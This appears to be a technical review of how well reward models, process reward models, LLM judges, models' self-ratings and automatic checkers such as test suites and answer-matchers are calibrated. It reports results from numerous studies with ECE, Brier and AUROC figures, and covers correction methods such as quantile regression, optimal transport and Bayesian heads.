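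Zhang and colleagues found that reward models preferred one response about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on all the annotators' labels. This is partly a failure of discrimination. If a model gives contested and agreed pairs the same margin between scores, rescaling the margin cannot separate them. A reward model that predicts a distribution of ratings distinguished the two kinds of pair better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models.

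These are averages over groups of pairs, not calibration errors. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) checks calibration more directly for several public preference models, including Skywork. Because the models may be overconfident, it applies histogram binning, which sorts their predicted probabilities into bins, using half of each dataset, and replaces each prediction with the share of pairs in its bin in which the first answer was preferred.

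### Success depends on which model finishes the solution

The right score for a partial solution depends on which policy will finish it, but a process reward model receives only the question and the steps so far.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts:

r − q_use = (r − q_train) + (q_train − q_use)

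Here r is the score, q_train is the success rate of the policy that produced the training data, and q_use is the success rate of the policy now in use. If the training policy correctly finishes a given partial solution 80% of the time and the current policy only 30%, a score of 0.8 is right for the training policy but 0.5 too high for the current one. More data from the training policy wouldn't correct this overestimate.

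To test this, they trained a process reward model for problems with images and had a small policy, InternVL2.5-2B, finish each partial solution 16 times. The reward model's scores were higher on average than the policy's success rates, both on a familiar set of geometry problems and, by a larger margin, on the unfamiliar MathVision set. When the success rates came from the training policy instead, the errors on the familiar problems centred on zero.

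Park and colleagues measured the overestimate for six policies. Each policy wrote eight solutions to every question, then eight continuations from every step of each solution. The share of continuations that reached the right answer was used to estimate the policy's probability of success from that step. The researchers compared these estimates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small open process reward model, on two problem sets. MATH500 has 500 competition problems similar to the reward model's training data, while the AIME set has 60 much harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

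| Policy | Accuracy on MATH500, one attempt | ECE on MATH500 | Accuracy on AIME, one attempt | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 3% | 0.284 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 8% | 0.476 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 9% | 0.401 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 14% | 0.508 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 9% | 0.355 |

On MATH500, the error is largest for the weakest policy and smallest for the strongest, as expected if the scores don't depend on which policy is solving the problem. To show the direction of the error, the paper also reports a positive Brier score, which squares and averages only the overestimates. Dividing it by the full Brier score shows that overestimates make up 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500, depending on the policy, and at least 96% on AIME.

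Trained reward models may overestimate success partly because many of them learn to predict whether the steps so far are sound, and a weak policy can start well and still fail.

### Hard and unfamiliar problems

ECE is higher on AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six policies. A reward model that doesn't detect how hard a new problem is will probably score it much like the problems it trained on. That score will be too high if the new problem is harder than the training problems, and too low if it is easier.

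Qiao and colleagues separated the effect of unfamiliar problems from the effect of a changed policy. They left Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems, out of training and measured success on it with the same policy that had labelled the training problems. The errors were still much larger than on familiar problems.

On MATH500, weaker policies have larger errors, but the AIME results don't follow this pattern. R1-Qwen-7B is the most accurate policy on AIME and has the highest ECE, perhaps because its steps look sound even when they lead to a wrong answer. Llama-3.2-1B has the lowest ECE, but its error is 0.49, the largest of the six, when every bin counts equally. Evidently, most of its partial solutions get low scores, which are roughly right, while the rarer high scores are badly wrong.

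### Picking the best answer favours overestimates

A verifier can be calibrated on single answers but overconfident on the answers that a best-of-N system selects. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with every answer right, and half are impossible, with every answer wrong. The verifier scores each answer either 0.8 or 0.2. An answer to an easy prompt has probability 0.8 of getting the higher score, and an answer to an impossible prompt has probability 0.2.

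This verifier is perfectly calibrated for single answers. Of every 100 answers, 50 get a score of 0.8, and 40 of those are from easy prompts, so 80% are right. The other 50 get a score of 0.2, and 10 of those, or 20%, are right.

Now the system samples ten answers per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. On an easy prompt at least one answer almost certainly gets 0.8. On an impossible prompt the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.893. Among selected answers that scored 0.8, the share that are right is therefore

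1 / (1 + 0.893) ≈ 0.53

Selection raises the average confidence of the chosen answers from 0.50 to 0.77, but their accuracy stays at 0.50 because on these prompts it makes no difference which answer the system picks. Answers scored 0.8 are right 73% of the time when the system picks the best of two samples and 60% when it picks the best of five, and their accuracy approaches 50% as the number of samples grows.

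Noise in the scores causes this overestimation. Each extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer to score high by luck, and taking the maximum selects the answer with the highest score. A verifier that always gave 1 on easy prompts and 0 on impossible ones would not have this problem. Anyone relying on a selected answer's score should check calibration on answers selected from the same number of samples. Training a policy to raise a reward model's score creates a similar pressure, because it reinforces answers with inflated scores along with good ones.

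### What an inflated estimate costs

If a policy has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For the chance of at least one success to reach a target C, this must be no more than 1 − C, so

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. Park and colleagues use this rule to decide how many solutions to sample for each question. With a target of 99% and a true p of 0.1, the rule asks for 44 samples. If the reward model puts p at 0.5, the rule asks for only 7, and the real chance that at least one is right is 52%. If it puts p at 0.9, the rule asks for 2, and the chance falls to 19%.

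With the Qwen reward model's original, inflated scores and a limit of 64 samples, the rule drew an average of only 1.04 samples per MATH500 question. It stops at one sample only if p is at least 0.99, so the reward model must have given nearly every question a score that high before seeing any of the solution. Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% of the questions right, about the same as with a single attempt, compared with 47.6% when choosing the best of 64 samples.

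The rule also assumes that the system can identify a correct answer whenever it has sampled one. This can be far from true. When ReasonEval-7B, another process reward model, was used to choose the best of 64 solutions from R1-Llama-8B, accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 67.3% for a single attempt. After recalibration, ReasonEval-7B's scores led to sample sizes comparable to those of the other reward models, but it still could not reliably pick the correct answer.

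### Recalibration with quantile regression

Park and colleagues corrected the scores by fine-tuning the reward model on success rates from the policy that would use it. They measured these rates on 500 training questions, with eight continuations from each partial solution as before. They replaced the model's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability, and trained it together with a small number of weights added inside the network. The true success probability should fall below the 10% quantile only one time in ten.

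The loss for quantile β, if the output is r and the measured success rate is p, is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

For the 10% quantile, an output that is 0.2 too high gives a loss of 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low gives a loss of 0.02. The expected loss is lowest when the output is too high only 10% of the time.

The low quantile is useful because even a calibrated average leads to too few samples. Suppose the reward model gives the same estimates for a group of questions, but p is 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. The average is 0.3, for which the rule gives 13 samples. That is enough for the easier questions, but the harder ones have only a 75% chance of getting at least one correct answer, so the overall chance is 87%, below the 99% target. The 10% quantile is 0.1, which gives 44 samples and meets the target for both halves.

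Across the six policies, fine-tuning lowered the range of ECE from 0.098–0.279 to 0.086–0.152 on MATH500, and from 0.236–0.508 to 0.004–0.098 on AIME, although the fine-tuning data contained no AIME problems. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because these policies rarely solve AIME problems, so a reward model can get a low ECE by giving nearly every answer a low score. With every bin weighted equally, the error on AIME was still between 0.13 and 0.40, so the occasional high score remained unreliable.

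The sampling rule worked much better when it used the corrected scores to set the number of samples, while the original scores still determined the answer. On MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B reached 46.2% with an average of 41 samples. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 83.7% with 15 samples, against 85.4% with all 64. On AIME, the rule used over 90% of the maximum number of samples, so it saved almost none. The benefit also depends on how inflated the original scores are. With the process reward model Math-Shepherd, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell slightly after the correction, from 84.4% with about 5.5 samples per question to 83.5% with 6.7.

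Park and colleagues also tried three standard corrections: temperature scaling (dividing every logit by one fitted number), histogram binning, and isotonic regression (fitting a rising step function from scores to success rates). All three reduced the error less than quantile regression did. They often helped with weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores are too high nearly everywhere, but typically failed on AIME. Each applies one curve to every score, so a 0.9 on an easy problem and a 0.9 on a hard one get the same correction. The fine-tuned model can use the question and the steps to distinguish them.

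Qiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on four benchmarks of problems that include images, using their own version of the quantile method. They fitted every correction on data from the training collection and averaged the errors over the four benchmarks.

| Correction | Brier score | Positive Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.244 | 0.290 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.280 |
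| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.261 | 0.297 |
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.151 | 0.187 |

The comparison doesn't include uncorrected scores for the same reward model. An uncorrected version trained on all the data had a Brier score of 0.209 and an ECE of 0.257, both better than the temperature-scaled version's. The extra training data may explain some of the difference, but temperature scaling can't have helped much here.

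### Optimal transport

Quantile regression requires the developer to choose the quantiles before training, and because the model learns each one separately, the 60% quantile can come out below the 50% one. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, with the usual squared distance as the measure of movement, this keeps the numbers in order, so the quantiles cannot cross. The researchers learn a map from the reward model's scores to measured success rates. The map also depends on the network's internal state, and they can read any quantile from it.

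Their sampling rule uses the whole distribution by averaging the chance of success over many quantiles. For the questions where p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, it would draw 38 samples, compared with 13 using the average p and 44 using the low quantile.

With the Qwen reward model, optimal transport lowered ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for quantile regression. The MATH500 figures are partly in-sample because they include questions used for training. The quantile baseline is also weaker than the original method because it trains only one new layer on top of a frozen network. On AIME, optimal transport left ECE between 0.09 and 0.42, while Park and colleagues report values below 0.10 for their fine-tuned model. Even the uncorrected scores have different errors in the two papers (0.77 and 0.51 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME), so the results aren't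 directly comparable and don't show that optimal transport beats the original method.

The correction worsened Math-Shepherd's calibration on AIME, raising ECE by an average of 48%. For R1-Qwen-7B, ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Ma and colleagues conclude that the method needs a reward model that already ranks solutions well, and they list sensitivity to unfamiliar problems as another limitation. Their tables suggest a reason for this sensitivity. On MATH500, Math-Shepherd mostly underestimated R1-Qwen-7B's chance of success, and overestimates made up only 31% of the squared error. A correction fitted to MATH500 would therefore raise the scores, which would be a mistake on AIME, where the policy usually fails. Ranking ability doesn't explain everything, because ECE fell on average for ReasonEval-7B, which picked answers badly in Park and colleagues' experiments.

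### Bayesian belief models

The success rates used for training are estimates. If a policy's true chance of success is 0.9, all eight continuations will succeed 43% of the time, and the training label will be 1. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) handles this with BetaPRM, a model that outputs a Beta distribution over the success probability. The distribution's mean is the score, and a second number, the concentration, sets how narrow the distribution is. Training makes the observed count of successes likely under this distribution, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the observed success rate exactly.

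Qiao and colleagues found that BetaPRM had a slightly worse average ECE than an ordinary process reward model on their four benchmarks (0.286 against 0.257), though it picked slightly better answers. A possible explanation, based on their split of the error, is that BetaPRM deals with noise in the training data but not with a change of policy.

BayesianPRM has 20 output heads that each predict a probability of success. A small network learns a weight for each head on a given partial solution, based on how well the heads predict success counts in held-out data. A second step shifts weight toward the lower predictions by multiplying each head's weight by exp(−r / 0.05), where r is the probability that head predicts. If two heads start with equal weights and predict 0.9 and 0.5, the combined prediction is almost exactly 0.5. If they predict 0.55 and 0.50, it is about 0.51.

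This lowered average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and the positive Brier score from 0.195 to 0.148. The positive Brier score is a poor guide on its own, because a model that always gives 0 gets a perfect score. Subtracting it from the full Brier score leaves the part due to underestimates, which rose from 0.015 to 0.026. The full score still improved on these benchmarks, from 0.209 to 0.173, because the error from overestimates fell by more than the error from underestimates rose. Accuracy with the best of 16 answers rose from 55.0% to 56.5%.

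The second step lowers a score only where the heads disagree. All the heads learn from the same training policy, so if they all overestimate a weaker policy, they may agree and the step will change little. It also never raises scores, which would be wrong for a policy stronger than the training one. The paper acknowledges that the correction is one-sided and that developers must set its strength by hand, though the best setting varies between datasets.

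Labels from the policy being tested made a larger difference. In the comparison with quantile regression, the held-out success counts came from InternVL3-8B, the policy tested, rather than from the older models used for the original training data. With that change, BayesianPRM's average ECE fell from 0.186 to 0.126 and its Brier score from 0.173 to 0.123.

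## How overconfident are language models when they judge answers?

Unlike a reward model, a judge usually hasn't been trained to predict success on the task. Its confidence depends on how the developer extracts it and on how hard the answers are to grade. Judges are often 10 to 40 percentage points too confident on difficult comparisons, though on easy ones their confidence can match or fall below their accuracy.

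### Four ways to get a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a number along with its verdict. This takes a few extra tokens and works even if the provider returns only text. But coarse scores produce ties. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a standard judge gave competing solutions the same score 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

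Reading the probability of the verdict token takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already calculated it, but some providers don't return it. It is also of little use for measuring the confidence of a judge that reasons before answering, because the verdict token mostly repeats the conclusion already written in the reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* describes this problem in its comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence.

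Kwok and colleagues apply the same idea to graded scores. Their judge scores each solution on a 20-level scale, and they average the levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge puts 0.5 on level 18, 0.3 on level 15 and 0.2 on level 10, the score is 15.5 instead of 18. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, successful solutions outscored failed ones in 73.1% of pairs when the score used one token and 77.5% when it used 20, which is an improvement in discrimination rather than calibration.

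A third method is to have the judge evaluate the same pair several times and use the share of verdicts that agree as the confidence. Ten repeats take about ten times as much compute as one. The last method is a probe, a small model that estimates confidence from the judge's internal activations. A probe adds almost no compute to a single judgment, but it requires access to the judge's weights and a large set of verdicts marked right or wrong.

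### Judges on hard comparisons

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table gives results for seven of the models, with accuracy from the run in which they stated their confidence.

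| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, ten repeats | ECE, verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

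GPT-4o did no better than chance, and its ECE was 0.39. Repeating the judgment made calibration worse for nine of the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4's figures are consistent with its ten verdicts nearly always agreeing, since its accuracy and ECE in that run add up to almost 99%. Repetition measures how stable a verdict is, and a judge can give the same wrong verdict all ten times. Repetition did improve calibration for DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models distilled from it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps because their reasoning varies more between runs.

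The lowest rows are hard to interpret. Guessing between two answers gets 50%, yet four of the 14 judges scored well below that, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. Their scoring might have counted unreadable replies, or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, as errors. If so, an ECE of 0.74 would partly measure something other than misplaced confidence.

The strongest judges were much more reliable at the top of the confidence scale. DeepSeek-R1 put 37% of its verdicts within five points of complete certainty, and all of those were right. It put 69% within ten points, and 91% of those were right. GPT-4o put 21% of its verdicts within ten points, and 71% of those were right.

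Tian and colleagues summarise this kind of result in a measure they call the TH-Score. If a is the accuracy of the verdicts in the extreme confidence bands (by default above 90 or below 10 on a scale of 100), then

TH-Score = (e^(a − 0.5) − 1) × share of verdicts in those bands

38% of GPT-4.1's verdicts fell there, and 83.5% of those were correct, which gives a TH-Score of 0.397 × 0.38, or 0.151, twice the published value. Two of the paper's tables also assign the same scores to different models, so individual TH-Scores need checking against the accuracies and shares.

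The TH-Score is also a poor measure of calibration. It is positive whenever accuracy in the bands is above 50%, even though the judge's stated confidence is at least 90% for most of those verdicts. A judge that always reports 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.105, while a perfectly calibrated judge that always reports 80% scores 0 because none of its verdicts fall in the bands. The score measures how useful a judge is to someone who will act only on near-certain verdicts.

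The proposed remedy is an ensemble in which another model, the "fuser", reads the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several judges and then gives its own verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE 0.064, compared with 80.0% and 0.108 for a simple majority vote. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly 34 times and incorrectly 12 times. GPT-4o overruled it correctly 6 times and incorrectly 112 times, which returned its accuracy to 49.7%. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate and worse calibrated as a fuser than on its own. Using this method therefore requires testing each candidate fuser as well as running every judge.

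Qwen3's improvement probably came mostly from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout in both runs, its mean confidence rose from about 89% alone to about 93% as a fuser.

### Probes on the judge's activations

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the judge's activations at the last token, to minimise the Brier score against whether each verdict was right. The training data came from a collection of about 22,900 comparisons, some labelled with an objectively correct answer and some with a human preference. The judges had to express their uncertainty in words before the verdict, so a probe could pick up hedging in the text.

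The table averages ECE over six judges built on Llama and Qwen models. The probes were trained on other comparisons from the two PPE sets, but not on any from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Test set | Stated number | Agreement of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE Preference | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

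The probes were best on the first three sets, using about a tenth of the compute needed to sample ten verdicts, but worst on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark being easier. Judges were right more often there, so their usual high stated confidence was close to their actual accuracy, while the probes' estimates remained conservative. The gap was largest for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, with an ECE of 0.007 for its stated confidence and 0.190 for the probe. Presumably the probes had learned success rates from harder comparisons, and those rates were too low for RewardBench.

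The probes marked fewer verdicts as highly confident than stated confidence did, but a larger share of those verdicts were right. This suggests that the probes do more than lower every score. Still, methods that read hidden states don't all improve both calibration and discrimination. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compares more than ten such methods. The best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) came from different kinds of method.

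### The hard-easy effect

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* finds that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 were 88% confident on average across all its question sets, but right 79% of the time. The models followed a pattern psychologists have long known in people, who are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law-school admission test and on detecting fabricated answers. On science trivia and reading comprehension, every model but the smallest was underconfident.

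Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval. Each question gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers know how hard each question is without inferring it from the models' mistakes.

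| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models lowered their confidence when the task got harder, but by too little. This alone can produce overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, and these errors can cancel if an evaluator pools the questions.

The study also measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of about 1 means confidence stays the same as questions get harder, and a slope of 0 means it falls in step with the rising difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

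LifeEval tests forecasts rather than verdicts on other models' answers, but the results for judges fit the same pattern. When the six judges tested by Radharapu and colleagues stated their confidence as a number, their calibration error was four times as high on JudgeBench as on RewardBench. JudgeBench consists of pairs chosen to be difficult, so a study that uses only this benchmark tests judges where their overconfidence should be greatest.

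The claim that judges are always overconfident is therefore false. On JudgeBench itself, repeated sampling left some Qwen judges underconfident. The method of Kwok and colleagues can't produce high confidence at all if one reads its output as a probability. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and applies the sigmoid to their difference, so the result never exceeds σ(1), or 0.73. The judge put the better solution first in about 77% of pairs, which makes it underconfident on average. (This does little harm in their system, which uses the values only to rank solutions.)

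There is better evidence that judges lower their confidence too little as comparisons get harder. An ECE measured on an easy benchmark will therefore understate a judge's miscalibration on hard cases, and a correction fitted on hard cases can make the judge underconfident on easy ones.

### Figures for frontier models

Most published figures for the newest models measure confidence in their own answers, not in their verdicts on other answers. The largest errors come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. The figures date from 18 February 2026.

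| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

Scale AI, which publishes the leaderboard, computes these figures as root-mean-square errors from the confidence each model states. They are never smaller than the ECE computed with the same bins, and are usually larger. The hard-easy effect predicts large errors on such a test, so the figures don't show that these models are 50 points overconfident on ordinary questions.

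Mistakes in the answer key add to the error, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding.

*ConfidenceBench*, from July 2026, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Two models had a lower (better) Brier score than the human tester, but this is a weak comparison with people because there was only one tester. Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports chance-level confidence. The most accurate model didn't have the best Brier score, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

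The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning improves calibration. *ConfidenceBench* found that it generally did, and LifeEval's results suggest the same. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) found that extra reasoning made calibration worse on questions about future events. Every frontier model it tested was overconfident, and only one beat a forecast based on the base rate. Reasoning may help less when the missing information is about the future, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

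Two models with the same ECE can also carry different risks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* scores models by how useful their confidence is for deciding whether to answer. Models with similar ECE got very different scores when one made more errors at very high confidence. Larger models tended to score better, but even frontier models sometimes made such errors.

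### The same answer, presented as the model's own

A model might overestimate how likely its own answers are to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this by changing who appeared to have given the answer. They placed each option of four-option multiple-choice questions in turn either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct.

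Six open models gave higher confidence when an answer was presented as their own. The average increase was 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a scale from "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the increase was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, showed increases of 8 to 22 points.

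Only one of the four options can be correct, so a coherent model's confidences in them would add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total across models ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

This experiment isolates the effect of presentation. The model hadn't chosen most of the answers presented as its own, and three of every four were wrong, so it is not surprising that lower confidence improved calibration. Tasks without listed options provide more useful evidence. On grade-school arithmetic, presenting the answer as the model's own raised confidence by 10 to 20 points and ECE by 0.08 to 0.14. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, the question also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so wording may explain part of the difference.

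Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend pasting the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence, which requires no training. This lowers the model's confidence, whereas sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would have raised it. Ordinary judge prompts already present answers this way, so the change matters mainly when a model rates its own answers.

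### Self-verification and answer likelihood

Self-rating takes a second pass through the model, so it should beat a signal available from the first. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two for five small open models on multiple-choice questions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, and P(True) was then measured for that choice. One likelihood baseline used the same averages to measure confidence. The other added up the log-probabilities without dividing by length, which sometimes led to a different choice.

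The table shows AUROC on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

| Model and benchmark | Average likelihood | Summed likelihood | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
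| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

With an error limit of 10% on ARC-Challenge, self-verification let Qwen-7B answer 46% of the questions, compared with 33% for summed likelihood and under 1% for average likelihood. Part of this gain may come from the model's low initial accuracy. It chose the right option only 60% of the time, and it may have detected some of its errors when prompted about them directly.

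On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood did better than self-verification for every model under the default prompt. TinyLlama's self-verification was worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is about the same size as Qwen-7B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. In some cases self-verification improved the ranking of answers but worsened ECE or the Brier score, so a developer would still have to recalibrate it before using a fixed threshold.

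### Explanations that remain untested

The framing experiment shows that models express more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model assumes it would not have given an answer it doubted, but they didn't test this. The experiment also doesn't show whether a judge favours its own writing when nothing in the prompt identifies the author. To test that, several models would each have to judge unlabelled answers from all of them, including their own.

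Another common explanation is that the writer and the judge make the same mistakes. If a model learned a misconception in training, it may both write the false answer and approve it. Phalod's weak results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation, but Phalod presents it only as an interpretation, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways. A direct test would keep the answers fixed and compare judges that share the writer's errors with equally accurate judges that don't.

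A model's confidence ratings of its own answers may also depend little on anything specific to that model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 models on six benchmarks and found no signs of metacognition particular to each model. If that is right, a model is no better at rating its own answers than another model with the same knowledge would be.

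The idea that models sound certain because their training text rarely expresses doubt is also conjecture. Chat models in the LifeEval study stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, much as people round their estimates. This suggests that they imitate how people report confidence, but it doesn't show that imitation makes their stated confidence too high.

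## Why do automatic checks and vote counts seem more certain than they are?

A developer can run tests on a model's code, match its answer against a key, or count how many samples agree, instead of asking the model how sure it is. These checks seem more objective than a judge's opinion, and people often treat a pass as proof that the answer is right. That is justified only if the check never accepts a wrong answer. If it sometimes does, the probability that a passing answer is right depends on what share of the answers were right before the check.

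### What a pass is worth

Suppose a test suite passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of a policy's programs are correct, then out of every 1,000 programs, 285 correct ones and 70 wrong ones pass. A program that passes therefore has a 285 / 355, or about 80%, chance of being correct. On harder tasks, where only 5% of the programs are correct, about 48 correct programs and 95 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has about a 33% chance of being correct.

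In general, if a check accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and a share π of all answers are right, then

P(right | pass) = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

| Programs that are correct | Passing programs that are correct | Failing programs that are correct | ECE if pass = 1 and fail = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 7.7% | 0.070 |
| 30% | 80% | 2.3% | 0.085 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.3% | 0.098 |

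ECE rises only slightly down the table, because few programs pass on hard tasks and those passes have little weight in the average. AUROC is 0.925 in every row because it depends only on t and f. An operator who looked only at these two numbers would miss that two out of three passes on the hard tasks are wrong.

Retrying makes a false pass more likely. If a system samples ten programs for a task the policy can't solve, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one passes 65% of the time.

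### Tests that pass wrong programs

A test suite runs a program on only some of its possible inputs, so a program can pass and still fail on others. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which automatically generates extra test inputs, and applied it to HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. Measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9% with 80 times as many tests, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

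Later audits looked at SWE-bench, which asks models to fix reported problems in real software and checks each patch with the developers' own tests. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), some of these tests never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and found that 28.4% of passing patches were wrong on 23 tasks in one version of the benchmark (Lite), and 15.7% on 26 tasks in another (Verified). The original tests for these tasks had already proved too weak, so the figures overstate the error rate for the whole benchmark. A patch can also fix the problem but break something else. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly incorrect to faulty additional changes.

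Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit that searched for wrong patches that would pass, and found at least one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled. This result matters for training because reinforcement learning also searches for whatever passes, but it is not an estimate of f for ordinary patches.

Extended tests can also be wrong. In an audit of MBPP, another set of programming problems, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong. When language models wrote tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

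### Answer checkers that reject right answers

Programs that compare a final answer with a key usually make the opposite mistake and reject right answers written in an unexpected form. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a reasoning model. GPT-4o judged which answers matched the key, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. At least 98% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. The table shows the share of right answers they accepted.

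| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The checkers rejected a correct answer that gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

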